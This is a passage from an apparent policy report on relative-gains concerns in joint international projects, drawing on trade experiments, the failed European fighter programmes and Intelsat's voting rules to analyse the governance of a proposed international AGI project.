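One difficulty with this design is that the partner either gains or gets hurt, and many people dislike hurting others. An experiment with 1,733 Americans in August 2018, during the US-China trade war, dealt with this by letting both sides gain. Some participants learned that removing import limits would benefit both Americans and Chinese, and others also learned that the Chinese would gain much more. The extra information lowered support by 0.71 on a 0-to-6 scale. When the partner was an unnamed "Country X", support fell by only 0.29, which may have been due to chance.

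Other participants in 2018 considered import limits that would help Americans and harm foreigners. Learning that the foreigners would lose more than Americans gained lowered support, by 0.57 for China and 0.80 for Country X. People who cared only about the gap between Americans and foreigners would have liked the policy more. Perhaps Mutz and Kim found no overall effect because the wish to get ahead and the reluctance to do harm cancelled each other out.

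How much a gap in gains bothers people may depend on the ratio between the gains as well as the difference. *Behavioural Decision Theory and the Gains Debate in International Politics* (Mulford and Berejikian, 2002) reports two prisoner's dilemma experiments in which the ratios between payoffs affected cooperation as much as the absolute differences did. In Grieco's formula, a partner that gains 10 to your 6 is as far ahead as one that gains 104 to your 100. If governments react as these participants did, they would mind the first gap much more.

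No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether the public, or officials, would share advanced AI with allies or with rivals. The trade results are a doubtful substitute, because voters do not negotiate treaties and a question about import limits gives them little reason to think about war. A useful experiment would vary who the partner is, how much more the partner gains and whether the partner could put the shared model to military use. It would preferably survey defence and trade officials separately, since they disagreed so widely over FSX.

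### Telling fear from other motives

Suppose state A would gain 6 from a joint project and state B would gain 10, and A demands 8 each. A may fear what B will do with its advantage. It may also just want more, or think that equal partners deserve equal shares, or have a chip industry lobbying for contracts. A makes the same demand in every case, so to tell these motives apart, a researcher has to ask how A would respond to a different offer.

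| Why A demands a larger share | If A is offered cash instead of work | If B were a harmless country | If B's gain fell and A's did not change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear for its security | Accepts only if the cash makes up for B's added power | Drops the demand | Becomes more willing |
| Greed | Accepts if the cash is worth more | Keeps the demand | Does not care |
| Fairness | Accepts if the total matches what it put in | Keeps the demand | May be satisfied |
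| A domestic industry | Refuses, because the firms want the work | Keeps the demand | Cares only if its firms compete with B's |

The clearest sign that A cares about more than its own wealth would be turning down a deal that makes it richer. Suppose A must choose between two final offers, one that gives 6 to A and 10 to B and another that gives 5 to A and 6 to B. If A counts only its own gain, it takes the first. With a k of 1, the first is worth 2 to A and the second 4, so A takes the second, giving up one unit of its own gain to deny B four.

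Even that choice would not prove that A was afraid, because A might find the first offer insultingly unequal. *Fair is Fair* (2015) combines a laboratory bargaining experiment with archival research on British, French and German diplomacy between the world wars, and treats fairness and reciprocity as motives in their own right. To separate these motives from fear, researchers would need to see whether A accepted the same division from a country that could never threaten it.

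A government may also refuse an agreement out of ordinary long-term self-interest. If Congress had expected the FSX agreement to bring American firms $480 million in work but later cost them $1 billion in lost aircraft sales, it could have rejected the agreement to avoid the net loss, without any concern about relative position. Some writers of the time saw no point in separating the two motives. Borrus and Zysman (1990), in *Industrial Competitiveness and American National Security*, argued that relative economic decline would soon weaken American power, so any debate about competitiveness had to be about national security too.

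What a government tries to keep from its partner can reveal more about its motives than its speeches do. The FSX critics wanted to protect the technologies with the most commercial promise, which suggests that they feared competition from Japanese airliners more than a Japanese military threat. The Pentagon had a security motive, but its officials avoided stating it openly for fear of offending Japan. They defended the agreement on the grounds of jobs and technology, so anyone relying on the public debate would have missed the motive that started the affair. Internal papers would be better evidence, especially if they showed a government rejecting a final offer that its own economists expected to make the country richer.

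Negotiating records exist only for deals that somebody proposed. Governments seldom offer to build weapons with an enemy, and when no offer is made, there is no failed negotiation to record. The agreements that can be studied therefore come mostly from pairs of states that trusted each other enough to start talking, which probably makes relative-gains fear look rarer than it is.

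## Why did joint European fighter programmes split?

Two of France's several attempts to develop combat aircraft with its neighbours broke down. In August 1985 it left talks with Britain, West Germany, Italy and Spain. The other four went on to build the Eurofighter, and France built the Rafale. In June 2026 France and Germany gave up the joint fighter at the centre of the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a programme they had launched in 2017 and Spain had joined in 2019. All the partners belonged to NATO, so both attempts failed among states that trusted each other enough to start.

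Relative-gains fear is one possible explanation. The others are rivalry between aircraft makers, military requirements that did not fit together, and disagreements over exports.

### The talks of 1983 to 1985

European governments had good economic reasons to share a fighter. In *The European armaments industry at the crossroads* (1990), Moravcsik put fixed costs at 30 to 40 per cent of the total for a new fighter developed by one European country. He also cited a rule of thumb that each doubling of production cuts an aircraft's unit price by 15 to 20 per cent, because workers and managers improve with practice. If four countries that each wanted 250 aircraft bought one design from one production line, output would double twice and the unit price would fall by roughly 28 to 36 per cent.

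In December 1983 the five air forces agreed on the outline of a common aircraft, but they wanted different things from it. France asked for a light fighter of about 8.5 tonnes empty that could also attack ground targets. Its navy needed a version for aircraft carriers, and a lighter aircraft could be sold abroad more cheaply. Britain insisted on about 11 tonnes, for more range and power in air combat. West Germany, which mainly wanted to defend its own airspace, proposed 9.5 tonnes as a compromise. Italy also needed an interceptor, and Spain wanted work that would develop its small aircraft industry. France wanted an engine from its state-owned maker Snecma, while Britain favoured one based on Rolls-Royce technology.

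France also wanted to lead. Its procurement agency, the Direction générale de l'armement (DGA), asked for Dassault to be prime contractor, with overall responsibility for the aircraft, and France sought close to half of the work. The other governments appear to have accepted Dassault in that role, West Germany reluctantly. Even so, on 2 August 1985 the head of the DGA, Émile Blanc, asked the defence minister, Charles Hernu, for permission to withdraw, and Hernu agreed. Meeting in Turin at the start of that month, Britain, West Germany and Italy decided to go ahead without France. Spain joined them in September.

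Both sides had prepared for a split. Dassault and British Aerospace had each been building a demonstrator, a test aircraft to prove new technology, and both aircraft flew in 1986.

Dassault also had commercial reasons to prefer its own design. Between 1960 and 1995 it exported 1,717 of the 2,841 combat aircraft it built, or about 60 per cent. Exports of Britain's three joint combat aircraft (the Jaguar, Tornado and Eurofighter) came to only 387, or 26 per cent of the total ordered.

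By 1985, the Jaguar had also given British officials reason to wonder how hard Dassault would try to sell a shared fighter. Britain and France developed the Jaguar together, and Dassault then took over Breguet, its French maker. Foreign customers eventually bought 192 Jaguars and 457 of Dassault's own Mirage F1s. The British partner negotiated all four Jaguar export contracts itself, against stiff French opposition.

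Going alone looked unwise at first. According to Moravcsik, Dassault had to produce about 40 export aircraft a year to avoid radical restructuring, and in 1986 and 1987 it received only one new foreign order. Sales recovered much later. In the French National Assembly's *Audition, à huis clos, de M. Joël Barre, Délégué général pour l'armement* (2021), the committee's chairwoman welcomed new Rafale sales and named Egypt, Greece and Croatia as customers. Dassault therefore entered the FCAS dispute with a successful aircraft of its own.

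### The Future Combat Air System

Emmanuel Macron and Angela Merkel launched FCAS, which the French call SCAF, in July 2017. *Rapport d'information sur le système de combat aérien du futur (SCAF)*, by the senators Le Gleut and Conway-Mouret (2020), describes a fighter that would fly with drones and exchange data with them through a secure network, the "combat cloud". It would replace the Rafale and the Eurofighter from about 2040 and probably serve until 2080. Press estimates of the total cost reached €100 billion.

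The partners divided the programme into seven parts, called pillars. Dassault led the fighter and the French firm Safran led the engine, with Germany's MTU as its main partner. The French Senate's *The Future Combat Air System* lists Airbus as leader of the combat cloud and the Spanish firm Indra as leader of the sensors, each with France's Thales as partner. France had pressed for a "best athlete" rule, under which each job would be led by a firm that had already shown it could do it. But the three governments had also agreed that each country should get jobs in proportion to what it paid. The Senate report notes that these aims could conflict, because a firm that joins to learn a skill cannot already be the best at it.

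Spain's entry in 2019 made Dassault's position harder. Julien's *The Death of FCAS*, a newsletter article that leans towards the French side, reports that Dassault's chief executive, Éric Trappier, told the French Senate in March 2021 that Spain's entry had changed the leadership of the programme. Trappier said in 2026 that Dassault had accepted a third of the work when Spain joined. The German and Spanish branches of Airbus held the other two thirds of the work on the fighter. If Dassault and Airbus had previously expected half each, Dassault went from expecting as much work as Airbus to having half as much, though it remained the nominal leader.

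Disagreements went to the three states' procurement agencies, and Airbus represented two of the states, Germany and Spain. Dassault could therefore lose two to one whenever both supported Airbus. This case fits poorly with Snidal's argument that relative gains matter less as members are added, because Spain's entry added to Airbus's side instead of bringing in a separate competitor.

Senators Le Gleut and Conway-Mouret reported that members of the Bundestag regarded Airbus as partly French, even though its defence arm employed 38,000 people in Germany. Some participants saw FCAS as a French project in which France had taken the best pillars. The senators disagreed, arguing that the drones and the combat cloud were as essential as the aircraft.

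The money came in small contracts. The first, for a joint concept study, was worth €65 million. The second, in February 2020, was worth €155 million, of which Germany paid half. Any German defence contract above €25 million needs the approval of the Bundestag's budget committee, so each stage gave German politicians another chance to set conditions. Le Gleut and Conway-Mouret wanted a single contract of more than €1 billion that would make the programme nearly irreversible.

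In March 2021 the French Senate's defence committee questioned the firms and then warned in a press release that the programme was close to stalling (Valpolini, *Clouds looming over FCAS?*, 2021). Trappier had said he had a "Plan B", but Dirk Hoke, the head of Airbus's defence division, told the senators there was none, according to Jennings (2021) of the defence publisher Janes. His colleague Antoine Bouvier listed alternatives, including an American fighter and a programme run with subcontractors instead of partners. He objected that none of them would give Europe strategic autonomy, meaning the ability to act without relying on the United States (Defense.info, *Next Gen Fighter*, 2021). Airbus had also invested €1 billion in drones over ten years and would close that business without FCAS, according to The Restless Technophile's *FCASmania round 2* (2021), a blog summary of the hearing.

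The governments signed a larger contract at the end of 2022, worth about €3.2 billion, for Phase 1B, the next stage of research. The contract didn't settle the dispute, and by Julien's account the partners never built a demonstrator that could fly.

Two German officials cited in Rinke's *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project* (2026) said that Macron and Chancellor Friedrich Merz had discussed the fighter at a summit in Montenegro in early June and had seen no prospect of breaking the deadlock. Julien describes Merz telling Macron of a decision, and accuses Germany and Airbus of preparing their exit while blaming France. It is hard to tell who wanted to leave first, because Rinke's sources were German and Macron's office had not yet commented. The news broke on the eve of the Berlin air show, where Airbus and Dassault had shaken hands on the project eight years earlier (Aviation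 Week, *FCAS Drama Ends In German-French Fighter Divorce*, 2026).

### The dispute over background know-how

The firms distinguished between background, which was what a firm already knew before FCAS, and foreground, which was what the partners would develop during the programme. France and Germany signed eight principles on the subject in December 2019. As Le Gleut and Conway-Mouret explain them, no firm would have to reveal its background. A firm that invented something new would own it, but would give the others the information they needed to maintain the aircraft and develop it further, without disclosing everything about how the invention was made.

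Trappier accepted that the partners should share foreground. According to The Restless Technophile's *Dassault CEO shoots down German-Spanish demands over FCAS* (2021), he objected to sharing background because Dassault would have to explain the reasons behind its design choices. This is the "know-why" that the Pentagon tried to keep Japan from acquiring in the FS-X affair. Partners who learned it could compete with Dassault if the project stopped two years later, and Julien quotes Trappier asking, in that case, "how would I be protected from the competition?" The two senators took his side. Le Gleut told colleagues in the French Senate's *Committee Examination* (2020) that such a programme left no room for "technological catch-up".

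Germany's case was that it was paying too, and that its air force would need to repair and modify the aircraft over forty years of service. Michael Schoellhorn, Hoke's successor at Airbus, complained to *Le Monde* that Dassault wanted to supply "black boxes", components that partners could use but not look inside. He said this would reduce Airbus to a supplier and cut German firms out of the most valuable work. Ingo Gerhartz, the head of the German air force, wanted firms to be able to pass on intellectual property rights "so that all partners can make their own developments in the future". The Bundestag made its approval of Germany's half of the 2020 contract conditional on the government naming key national technologies and guaranteeing that Germany could design, produce and obtain them. Without that guarantee, Germany might pay for much of a new technology and then have to ask France for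 it when it wanted its next aircraft.

Julien presents Trappier's question as a direct answer to Gerhartz, but the two men seem to have been talking about different things. Trappier was worried about background, while in Julien's own account the German side asked to reuse jointly developed technology, which is foreground. Bouvier told the French Senate that he agreed with Dassault about background, and that firms should share it only in very restricted cases. Airbus, Dassault and MTU had all told Le Gleut and Conway-Mouret in 2020 that background obviously had to be protected. But at a Senate hearing in March 2021, Senator Cédric Perrin told France's armed forces minister that the Germans and Spaniards were now demanding it.

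Both accounts could be true, because foreground and background technology are hard to separate in practice. Suppose engineers improve Dassault's existing flight-control software for the new fighter. The improvement is foreground, but Airbus could not safely change it without understanding the older software underneath. The more freedom Airbus had to modify the aircraft, the more background it would need.

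The prospect of cancellation made this much worse. Suppose Dassault would gain 10 from a completed joint fighter, but would lose 20 in later sales if it shared its know-how and the programme then collapsed. If the probability of collapse is p, the expected value of sharing is 10(1 − p) − 20p, or 10 − 30p, so Dassault should refuse to share when p is above one third. If it keeps its know-how, it loses nothing if the programme collapses, so it can stay in at any p.

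Germany had the opposite problem. Suppose it pays 6 towards development and the programme then collapses. It loses 1 if it can reuse technology worth 5, and 6 if it can't. Both sides were trying to protect themselves against a collapse, but Germany's protection depended partly on technology that Dassault wanted to keep. Each refusal to compromise presumably made a collapse more likely, which gave both sides more reason to refuse.

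A company that brought its training methods into a joint AI project would have a more serious version of Trappier's problem. A rival that learns how Dassault designs a fighter still needs years and a factory to use that knowledge, but an AI laboratory that already had enough chips could perhaps try out a partner's method within weeks.

### Military requirements and exports

Both times, France's armed forces needed a different aircraft from their partners'. In 1985 France was the only partner that wanted a carrier aircraft. France needed FCAS to fly from its carriers and carry its nuclear weapons, and Perrin complained in 2021 that Germany and Spain almost systematically resisted both roles. In 2026 Merz said that Germany did not need a nuclear-capable jet that could land on a carrier, and he questioned whether its air force needed a new manned fighter at all.

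Differing requirements alone are a weak explanation for the 1985 split. France and Britain wanted aircraft of very different weights, but West Germany proposed a compromise only one tonne above the French figure. The Rafale that France later built weighs about 10 tonnes empty, more than the aircraft West Germany had proposed. This suggests that France could have accepted the compromise, though it doesn't prove that the French requirement was a pretext, because designs tend to get heavier during development.

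By 2020 the partners no longer disagreed about weight. Le Gleut told the Senate committee that the new fighter might weigh 30 tonnes, compared with a maximum of 24 for the Rafale, and that France would need a bigger carrier. The partnership still failed, even though France was now willing to adapt its ships to a heavier aircraft.

Germany had also known about the carrier and nuclear roles when it signed up. In 2020 it had a nuclear requirement too, since its pilots would carry American bombs in a NATO war. In 2022 it decided to buy American F-35s for that task, which made the new fighter less necessary. Differing requirements therefore help explain why the project ended in 2026 and not in 2021. They can't explain why the firms argued about intellectual property, which would have been an issue even if all three air forces had wanted the same aircraft.

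Exports mattered more in 1985 than in 2026. Dassault depended on foreign sales, and a heavier, more expensive aircraft would have been harder to sell. A joint aircraft would also have given other governments a say in who could buy it. The French had the same worry about Germany in FCAS. Le Gleut and Conway-Mouret report that German export licences for small components could take more than a year, and that some French firms had begun to design "German-free" products.

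But France and Germany had dealt with this in an October 2019 agreement that named FCAS among the programmes it covered. Neither government could stop the other from exporting a joint product unless the sale harmed its own direct interests or national security. A government that objected had to say so within two months and do all it could to propose alternatives. This seemed to the senators to settle the matter for joint programmes.

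A future German government could still have interpreted "national security" broadly. Berlin had already narrowed its reading of a related clause on components, though it later granted many of the licences. Export policy gives France a good reason to want control over a fighter, but it poorly explains the final break, which Rinke attributed to disputes over control and specifications.

### Fear between states and rivalry between firms

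There is some evidence that the states feared each other's relative gains. When the committee discussed FCAS in 2020, one French senator said that France must never lose its expertise and its head start. Hélène Conway-Mouret told the same meeting that Germany feared the weight of France's experienced arms industry, while France suspected Germany of using the programme to build up skills and protect jobs. She said all three partners feared that the others had ulterior motives.

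The French worried that German firms would catch up, and the Germans worried that French firms would stay ahead permanently. These were fears about relative position, not about attack. They fit John Matthews's argument about gains that accumulate, since a firm that learns to design one fighter is better placed to design the next. They do not fit Powell's explanation, which depends on the possible use of force. Moravcsik found that security concerns rarely decided even whether governments bought weapons at home. Politicians cared more about jobs, investment and exports.

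The leaders abandoned the fighter, the part of the programme on which Dassault and Airbus competed most directly. If the governments had feared each other's gains in general, the trouble should have spread evenly across the programme, because the same states took part in every pillar, just as the same two partners took part in every Tokyo Round code that Grieco studied. But Safran and MTU agreed on who would lead the engine after difficult negotiations, and in June 2026 officials hoped to continue with the combat cloud, which has obvious military value. The cloud's survival is not strong evidence, however, because a European source told Rinke that keeping the FCAS name for it would save face.

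Moravcsik wrote in 1990 that disagreements over which companies should go on designing weapons were the main obstacle to agreement on recent proposals for large joint projects. A fighter stays in service for decades, so a company that misses one contract may not survive to compete for the next. Dassault made the Rafale, and Airbus was a partner in the Eurofighter. Each wanted to be able to design a complete fighter when the programme ended, but a joint programme did not need two firms that could do so.

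This explains why France left in 1985 even though its partners had apparently agreed to let Dassault lead. Even as leader, Dassault would have had to share work and exports that it could keep by building the Rafale. It also explains why Macron and Merz could not rescue FCAS despite months of trying, since the firms had to do the work and neither could risk strengthening the other.

Many rivals have built aircraft together. British, German and Italian firms developed the Tornado and then stayed together for the Eurofighter. British Aerospace, like Dassault, had its own demonstrator. France was also not unusual in relying on its own arms industry. By Moravcsik's figures, it bought about 80 per cent of its major weapons at home in the late 1980s, and Britain 75 per cent.

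The difference may lie in how far each government let its firms refuse joint projects. British governments had repeatedly pushed their aircraft makers into them, even when the makers preferred their own designs. In France, the officials who bought aircraft and the managers who sold them knew each other well. Blanc had attended the same two engineering schools as Serge Dassault, and from 1986 to 1989 he ran Snecma, whose engine France had wanted in the joint fighter. He may still have acted out of a belief that France needed to be able to build a whole fighter, rather than to serve the firms. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because a state that believes this will often want what its national champion wants.

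Trappier's evidence to the French Senate on 1 July 2026 offers one way to separate a government's worry about a foreign power's gains from a firm's worry about a rival. According to Großwald's *Dassault's Trappier Floats a Super-Rafale Fallback and Confirms an Airbus Eurodrone Rupture* (2026), he said that Dassault had the skill to build a new fighter without Germany or Spain but could not pay for a completely new one alone, so an improved Rafale was the fallback. He was open to a partner from outside Europe as long as France led. Air Data News' *Dassault leaves door open to new fighter partners after FCAS collapse* adds that he wanted the partners to define responsibilities and governance clearly from the start. A firm chiefly worried about Airbus would have reason to prefer a partner outside Europe to Germany, but a government chiefly worried about a foreign power's gains would have little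 reason to pass over its closest ally.

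## Who would control the decisions of a joint AI project?

Dassault formally led the joint European fighter but could still be outvoted two to one in disputes. Control would be even harder to settle in a joint AI project, because governments could not list in advance everything they would have to decide. In the earlier examples, A and B knew before signing that cooperation would bring them 6 and 10. In practice, those numbers would depend on later choices about what to train the model for and who could use it. Suppose one plan brings 6 to A and 10 to B, while another brings 7 to A and 8 to B. With a k of 1, A values the first plan at 2 and the second at 6. If B controls the decision, it will probably choose the first.

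Under majority rule, a member with more than half the votes can pass any proposal. A veto is weaker because it only stops proposals, and its value depends on what happens when members don't agree. A member could use one to keep a model from being released or a training run from being halted. Whoever manages the project day to day can also steer it without winning a vote, by drafting budgets, testing models, writing the proposals that members vote on, and settling whatever is too small or too urgent for a vote.

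### Intelsat's first rules

Intelsat is the best historical case of a leading power sharing formal control while keeping most of the real control. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded it in 1964 to own and run a global satellite communications system. According to *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2025), the United States could have built the system alone. It wanted partners largely because a shared system serving poor countries would be a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union.

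Each member's votes matched its quota, the percentage of the costs that it paid. The founders based the quotas on international telephone traffic but also counted domestic calls over 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American quota because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. The annex to the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) lists 61 per cent for the United States, 8.4 for Britain and 6.1 each for France and West Germany. MacAskill and Hadshar give the American share as 60.1 per cent, which may be a slip. The difference matters because later members could take up to 17 per cent in total, with existing quotas reduced in proportion. The United States would keep a majority if its quota fell from 61 per cent to about 50.6, but not if it fell from 60.1 to 49.9.

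Ordinary decisions needed a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Fourteen matters, including the budget, large contracts, launches and the type of satellite, needed the largest member's votes plus at least 12.5 more. The other founders, with 39 votes between them, could not decide any of these matters without the United States, which itself needed some of their votes.

Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5 votes, 4 short of the 12.5 the United States needed from other members, so it also needed a European partner. After 60 days without agreement, the requirement fell to 8.5 for several of the decisions needed to get the first satellites into service, and the three countries' votes were then enough. The Europeans, with 30.5 votes, could delay these decisions for two months but not stop them. MacAskill and Hadshar note that Washington had insisted on bringing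 Canada, Australia and Japan into the talks as a counterweight to Europe.

In practice, members took most decisions unanimously, probably partly because the Americans listened to their allies and partly because the allies saw no point in opposing a member that would win anyway. The United States needed other countries to build ground stations or let American firms build them, and it could not make them do so by outvoting them.

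The manager was the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), a private American company that Congress had created in 1962. Comsat also signed the agreement on behalf of the United States, so it proposed decisions as manager and then cast 61 per cent of the votes on them. It prepared the annual budgets, recommended which satellites to build and chose the contractors, though contracts above $500,000 needed the other members' approval under the 12.5-vote rule. It had ordered the first satellite before the agreement existed, and the members accepted its earlier contracts as binding.

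The other members had some means of checking Comsat's work. Their representatives could demand any information they needed to do their jobs, and technicians they nominated could help assess designs, though Comsat had to approve the technicians.

Unhappy members of Intelsat had no alternative to it. European governments considered threatening to build a rival satellite system but concluded that they lacked the technology. Only the United States could launch satellites for them, and a 1965 presidential directive banned American launches of communications satellites outside Intelsat.

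### The renegotiation

Europe accepted these terms partly because they were temporary. Everyone expected the American technical lead to shrink, which would give Europe a stronger bargaining position later, and American negotiators tried to make the interim period last as long as possible. The founders aimed to have new arrangements in force by January 1970, but these took effect only in February 1973. The old agreement stayed in force until then, so the United States kept its majority for three extra years.

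A former American negotiator recalled in an interview for the COMSAT History Project that the members, some 69 by then, wanted an international organisation instead of one dominated by the United States. Washington had to compromise on Comsat's future role, among other questions.

Under the new *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), votes on the board of governors depended on how much each member used the system, and no governor could cast more than 40 per cent. Substantive decisions needed the support of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all but three governors, regardless of their share of the votes. With 40 per cent, the American governor could still block the first route, because the others had only 60 per cent. To block the second, the United States needed three other governors to join it. A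 separate assembly gave each state one vote. It decided on treaty amendments and confirmed the appointment of the director general, but on many other matters it could only make recommendations.

Comsat gave up management much more slowly. It kept a contract to run the system for six more years, until 1979. At first Intelsat's secretary general could watch Comsat's major contract negotiations but not take part in them, and had no authority to supervise the company. The director general, who would have that authority, did not have to take office until the end of 1976. Intelsat's headquarters stayed in Washington.

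One dispute from these talks shows how much can depend on the rule for failed votes. States that wanted separate international satellite systems had to consult the assembly, which would find for or against them. A US State Department document records two readings of the rule. Under one, a finding against a system needed a two-thirds vote. Under the other, which the American delegation shared, a system was automatically rejected unless two-thirds voted in favour. A system with 60 per cent support would therefore be rejected only under the American reading. The difference mattered because Washington had told European ministers what it would do if the assembly found against them.

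The United States gave up its majority six years before Europe had its own launcher, so a promise to renegotiate can have value even when the stronger side could refuse. But by then it had already made the early choices it cared about most, especially the type of satellite.

### "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this model to AI. Its central idea, according to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), is to let the United States "call the shots day to day" while giving other countries real influence over a few decisions. The author calls the note work in progress and is sure that many of the specifics are wrong. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, says it has no current plans to take this research further.

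The project would have nine founding members. Five belong to the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the semiconductor industry. Taiwan would be left out of the founding group in the hope that China might then join.

The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. The plan reserves 10 per cent for all countries "in good standing", meaning those that do not train frontier models without permission or attack members. Half of this would be divided equally among them and half by population. Later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages. Votes would be proportional to equity, but only countries could vote. Most decisions would need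 a simple majority. Major ones would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

### Counting the votes

Because the United States would hold 52 percent of the vote, the other members could not outvote it on ordinary matters, even together. Their equity would entitle them to profits but give them no power over those decisions.

The United States would have a veto over major decisions, because the others could not reach two-thirds of the votes without it. To pass one, it would also need the support of five of the other eight founders. Its four Five Eyes partners would leave it one short, so the four semiconductor countries could block it by voting together.

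A common way to measure voting power is to assume that each member votes yes or no at random and count how often its vote changes the result. If the United States alone has two-thirds of the votes, so that only the founders' consent is in doubt, its vote changes the result in 93 of 256 cases, or about 36 per cent. Each of the other founders changes it in 35 of 256, or about 14 per cent. The United States would then have less than three times the voting power of New Zealand, even though it held about 28 times the average equity of the smaller founders. Governments do not vote at random, so these figures are only a rough guide to how much the founders' rule would protect the smaller founders.

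That rule is missing from the draft treaty in the proposal's appendix, which requires only two-thirds of the votes for major decisions. The omission may be an oversight, but it could remove the only limit on the United States. If companies bought all of the 23 per cent, those shares would carry no votes, and the United States would hold 52/77 of the remaining votes, or 67.5 per cent, which is above the two-thirds threshold. Its share would be higher if the equity reserved for countries in good standing did not vote either. The proposal leaves this unclear, but it gives board seats only to countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment, and few countries would reach that through the reserved equity.

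| Who buys the 23 per cent | US share of votes if the reserved 10 per cent votes | US share if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Companies only | 67.5% | 77.6% |
| Half companies, half states | 58.8% | 66.2% |
| States only | 52.0% | 57.8% |

The United States would probably start near the top of the table, because unsold equity carries no votes. If the reserved equity carries votes, the American share of the vote falls below two-thirds once other states have bought more than 1 of the 23 points for sale. If it doesn't, that happens once they have bought more than 11.

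Until then, under the draft treaty, the United States could make every major decision alone, including amending the treaty. A smaller founder should want the founders' rule written into the treaty, and perhaps a limit on how much companies can buy.

If states bought the full 23 per cent and the reserved equity carried votes, the United States would need another 14.7 votes on major decisions. The other eight founders would have 15 between them, so if any one withheld its support, the United States might have to seek votes from later members. China could in principle be one of these, and if it bought the full 23 per cent, it would have more votes than the eight smaller founders combined.

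### One state, one vote

If each founder had one vote, any five could outvote the United States, which would have supplied about 78 per cent of the founders' money. Washington would be very unlikely to accept this. It kept the first satellite negotiations away from the United Nations partly because it expected developing countries to demand equal votes.

Equal voting would also create relative-gains problems. Five members that contributed little could vote to share the model's benefits equally, and the leading power would lose more of its lead than it agreed to when it joined. The founders' rule is a compromise because it gives each state an equal vote, but only to block decisions.

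Eric Posner and Al Sykes, in *Voting rules in international organizations*, attribute such problems more to the difficulty of designing a rule that is efficient and protects each member's legitimate interests than to the behaviour of great powers. They argue that quadratic voting could, in theory, do both. Members would buy votes on each issue, paying the square of the number they bought, so a small country could concentrate on the few issues it cared about most. Wealth would still count, since a government willing to spend 100 times as much as another would get 10 times as many votes.

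### Which decisions would members fight over?

Forethought's list of major decisions includes the "alignment targets", the basic values and rules that developers train a model to follow. One purpose of these targets would be to stop the model from being loyal to any single country or person. Members would easily agree on that aim but argue about specific cases, such as whether the model should help one member's intelligence service spy on another member.

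The model's strengths could matter more to the balance of gains, and the list does not cover them. If the developers focused on coding and did little on medicine, members with large software industries and cyber forces would gain most, perhaps without any vote. The project would hire one or more companies to do this work, and Forethought names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as examples. Choosing the company is a major decision under the draft treaty. After that, the other founders would depend on the company to tell them what it was building, much as Intelsat's members depended on Comsat, although the company would have no vote of its own.

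A pause in development is not on the list of major decisions either. The draft requires a supermajority to agree on a "responsible scaling policy", which would normally set out the safeguards developers need before they build more capable models. The policy could order a pause in certain circumstances, but somebody would have to judge whether those circumstances had arisen. If that were an ordinary decision, the United States would make it alone. If it were a major decision, the advantage would depend on whether founders had to vote to stop training or to continue it. The United States and three allies could keep training going if six founders had to vote to stop it, whereas any four founders could halt training if six had to vote to continue.

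Members would also disagree about which countries to serve. Under the draft, deciding whether a country is in good standing is a major decision, and a country not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade with members. Germany or South Korea might hesitate to lose an important market because Washington distrusted that country's government. Members would also need the project's permission for any training run of their own above 10²⁷ FLOP, about 50 times the compute used to train GPT-4. The draft does not list these approvals as major decisions, so the United States could approve an American company's run and refuse a Japanese one by simple majority.

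Deployment is on the list, but how much this protects members depends on what counts as deployment. A company might use a new model in its own laboratory for months, to write software or improve the next model, before asking the members to approve its release. By the time they voted, the company and its home country could have gained a great deal. A weaker member would want the treaty to count internal use of models above some level of capability as deployment, and to set a short deadline for decisions. Sixty days is a brief delay for a satellite that takes years to build, but a developer could do a lot with a finished model in that time.

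### Can a vote protect members from the host?

Under the proposal in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, half of the project's compute would be in the United States. American police, courts and soldiers could reach those data centres, and if the US government lost a vote, it could order the operators to ignore the result. The proposal tries to address this by splitting the encrypted weights among the founders and giving their leaders access to kill switches in the data centres. *An international project to develop AGI* acknowledges in a footnote that the United States might plausibly reject the switches.

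Intelsat's later history is a mild warning. In 1984 President Reagan allowed American companies to compete with it. The 1971 agreement required members to consult the assembly before setting up separate international systems and to avoid doing Intelsat significant economic harm, but the assembly could only make recommendations. The members lost some business, a much smaller loss than losing control of the world's most capable AI model would be.

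Votes can still restrain a host that needs its partners. The United States depends on foreign researchers, and on the Netherlands for the machines that make advanced chips. If it ignored a vote, it could lose future supplies, money and staff. Powell's point about the cost of force therefore also applies to breaking an agreement. But this protection could weaken as the project succeeds. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that American dependence on allies could change once the United States owns enough chips to develop AGI. By then the project's model might also do much of the foreign researchers' work.

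The same problem affects the promise to renegotiate. The rules in Forethought's draft are interim, to be replaced by definitive ones within five years of the development of AGI, or in 2045 if that comes first. Intelsat's European members could expect to bargain from a stronger position later, but the smaller founders of an AI project might be far weaker five years after AGI than when they signed, particularly if AI had sped up its own development in American data centres.

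The other member states might sign anyway, because they would have no vote if the United States built AGI alone. If they do, they would do better to ask for voting shares that change automatically on a fixed date, while the United States still needs their chip-making equipment, than to ask for a promise of talks after AGI.

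## How is the work divided, and what does the division cost?

A member that loses a vote can still benefit from a joint project if its own firms get the contracts. Governments often fix each member's share of the work in advance. The European Space Agency (ESA) ties contracts to what each member pays in, and the Eurofighter partners tied them to the number of aircraft each planned to buy.

### Geographic return at the European Space Agency

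ESA aims to give each member's firms contracts in proportion to the member's contribution. It measures this with a return coefficient, which it defines as the member's share of the value of all contracts awarded among the members, divided by its share of contributions. The ideal coefficient is 1.

Suppose a member pays 20 per cent of the contributions and its firms receive 17 per cent of the contracts. Its coefficient is 17/20, or 0.85. If ESA has placed contracts worth 1,000, those firms have received 170, which is 30 short of an exact return.

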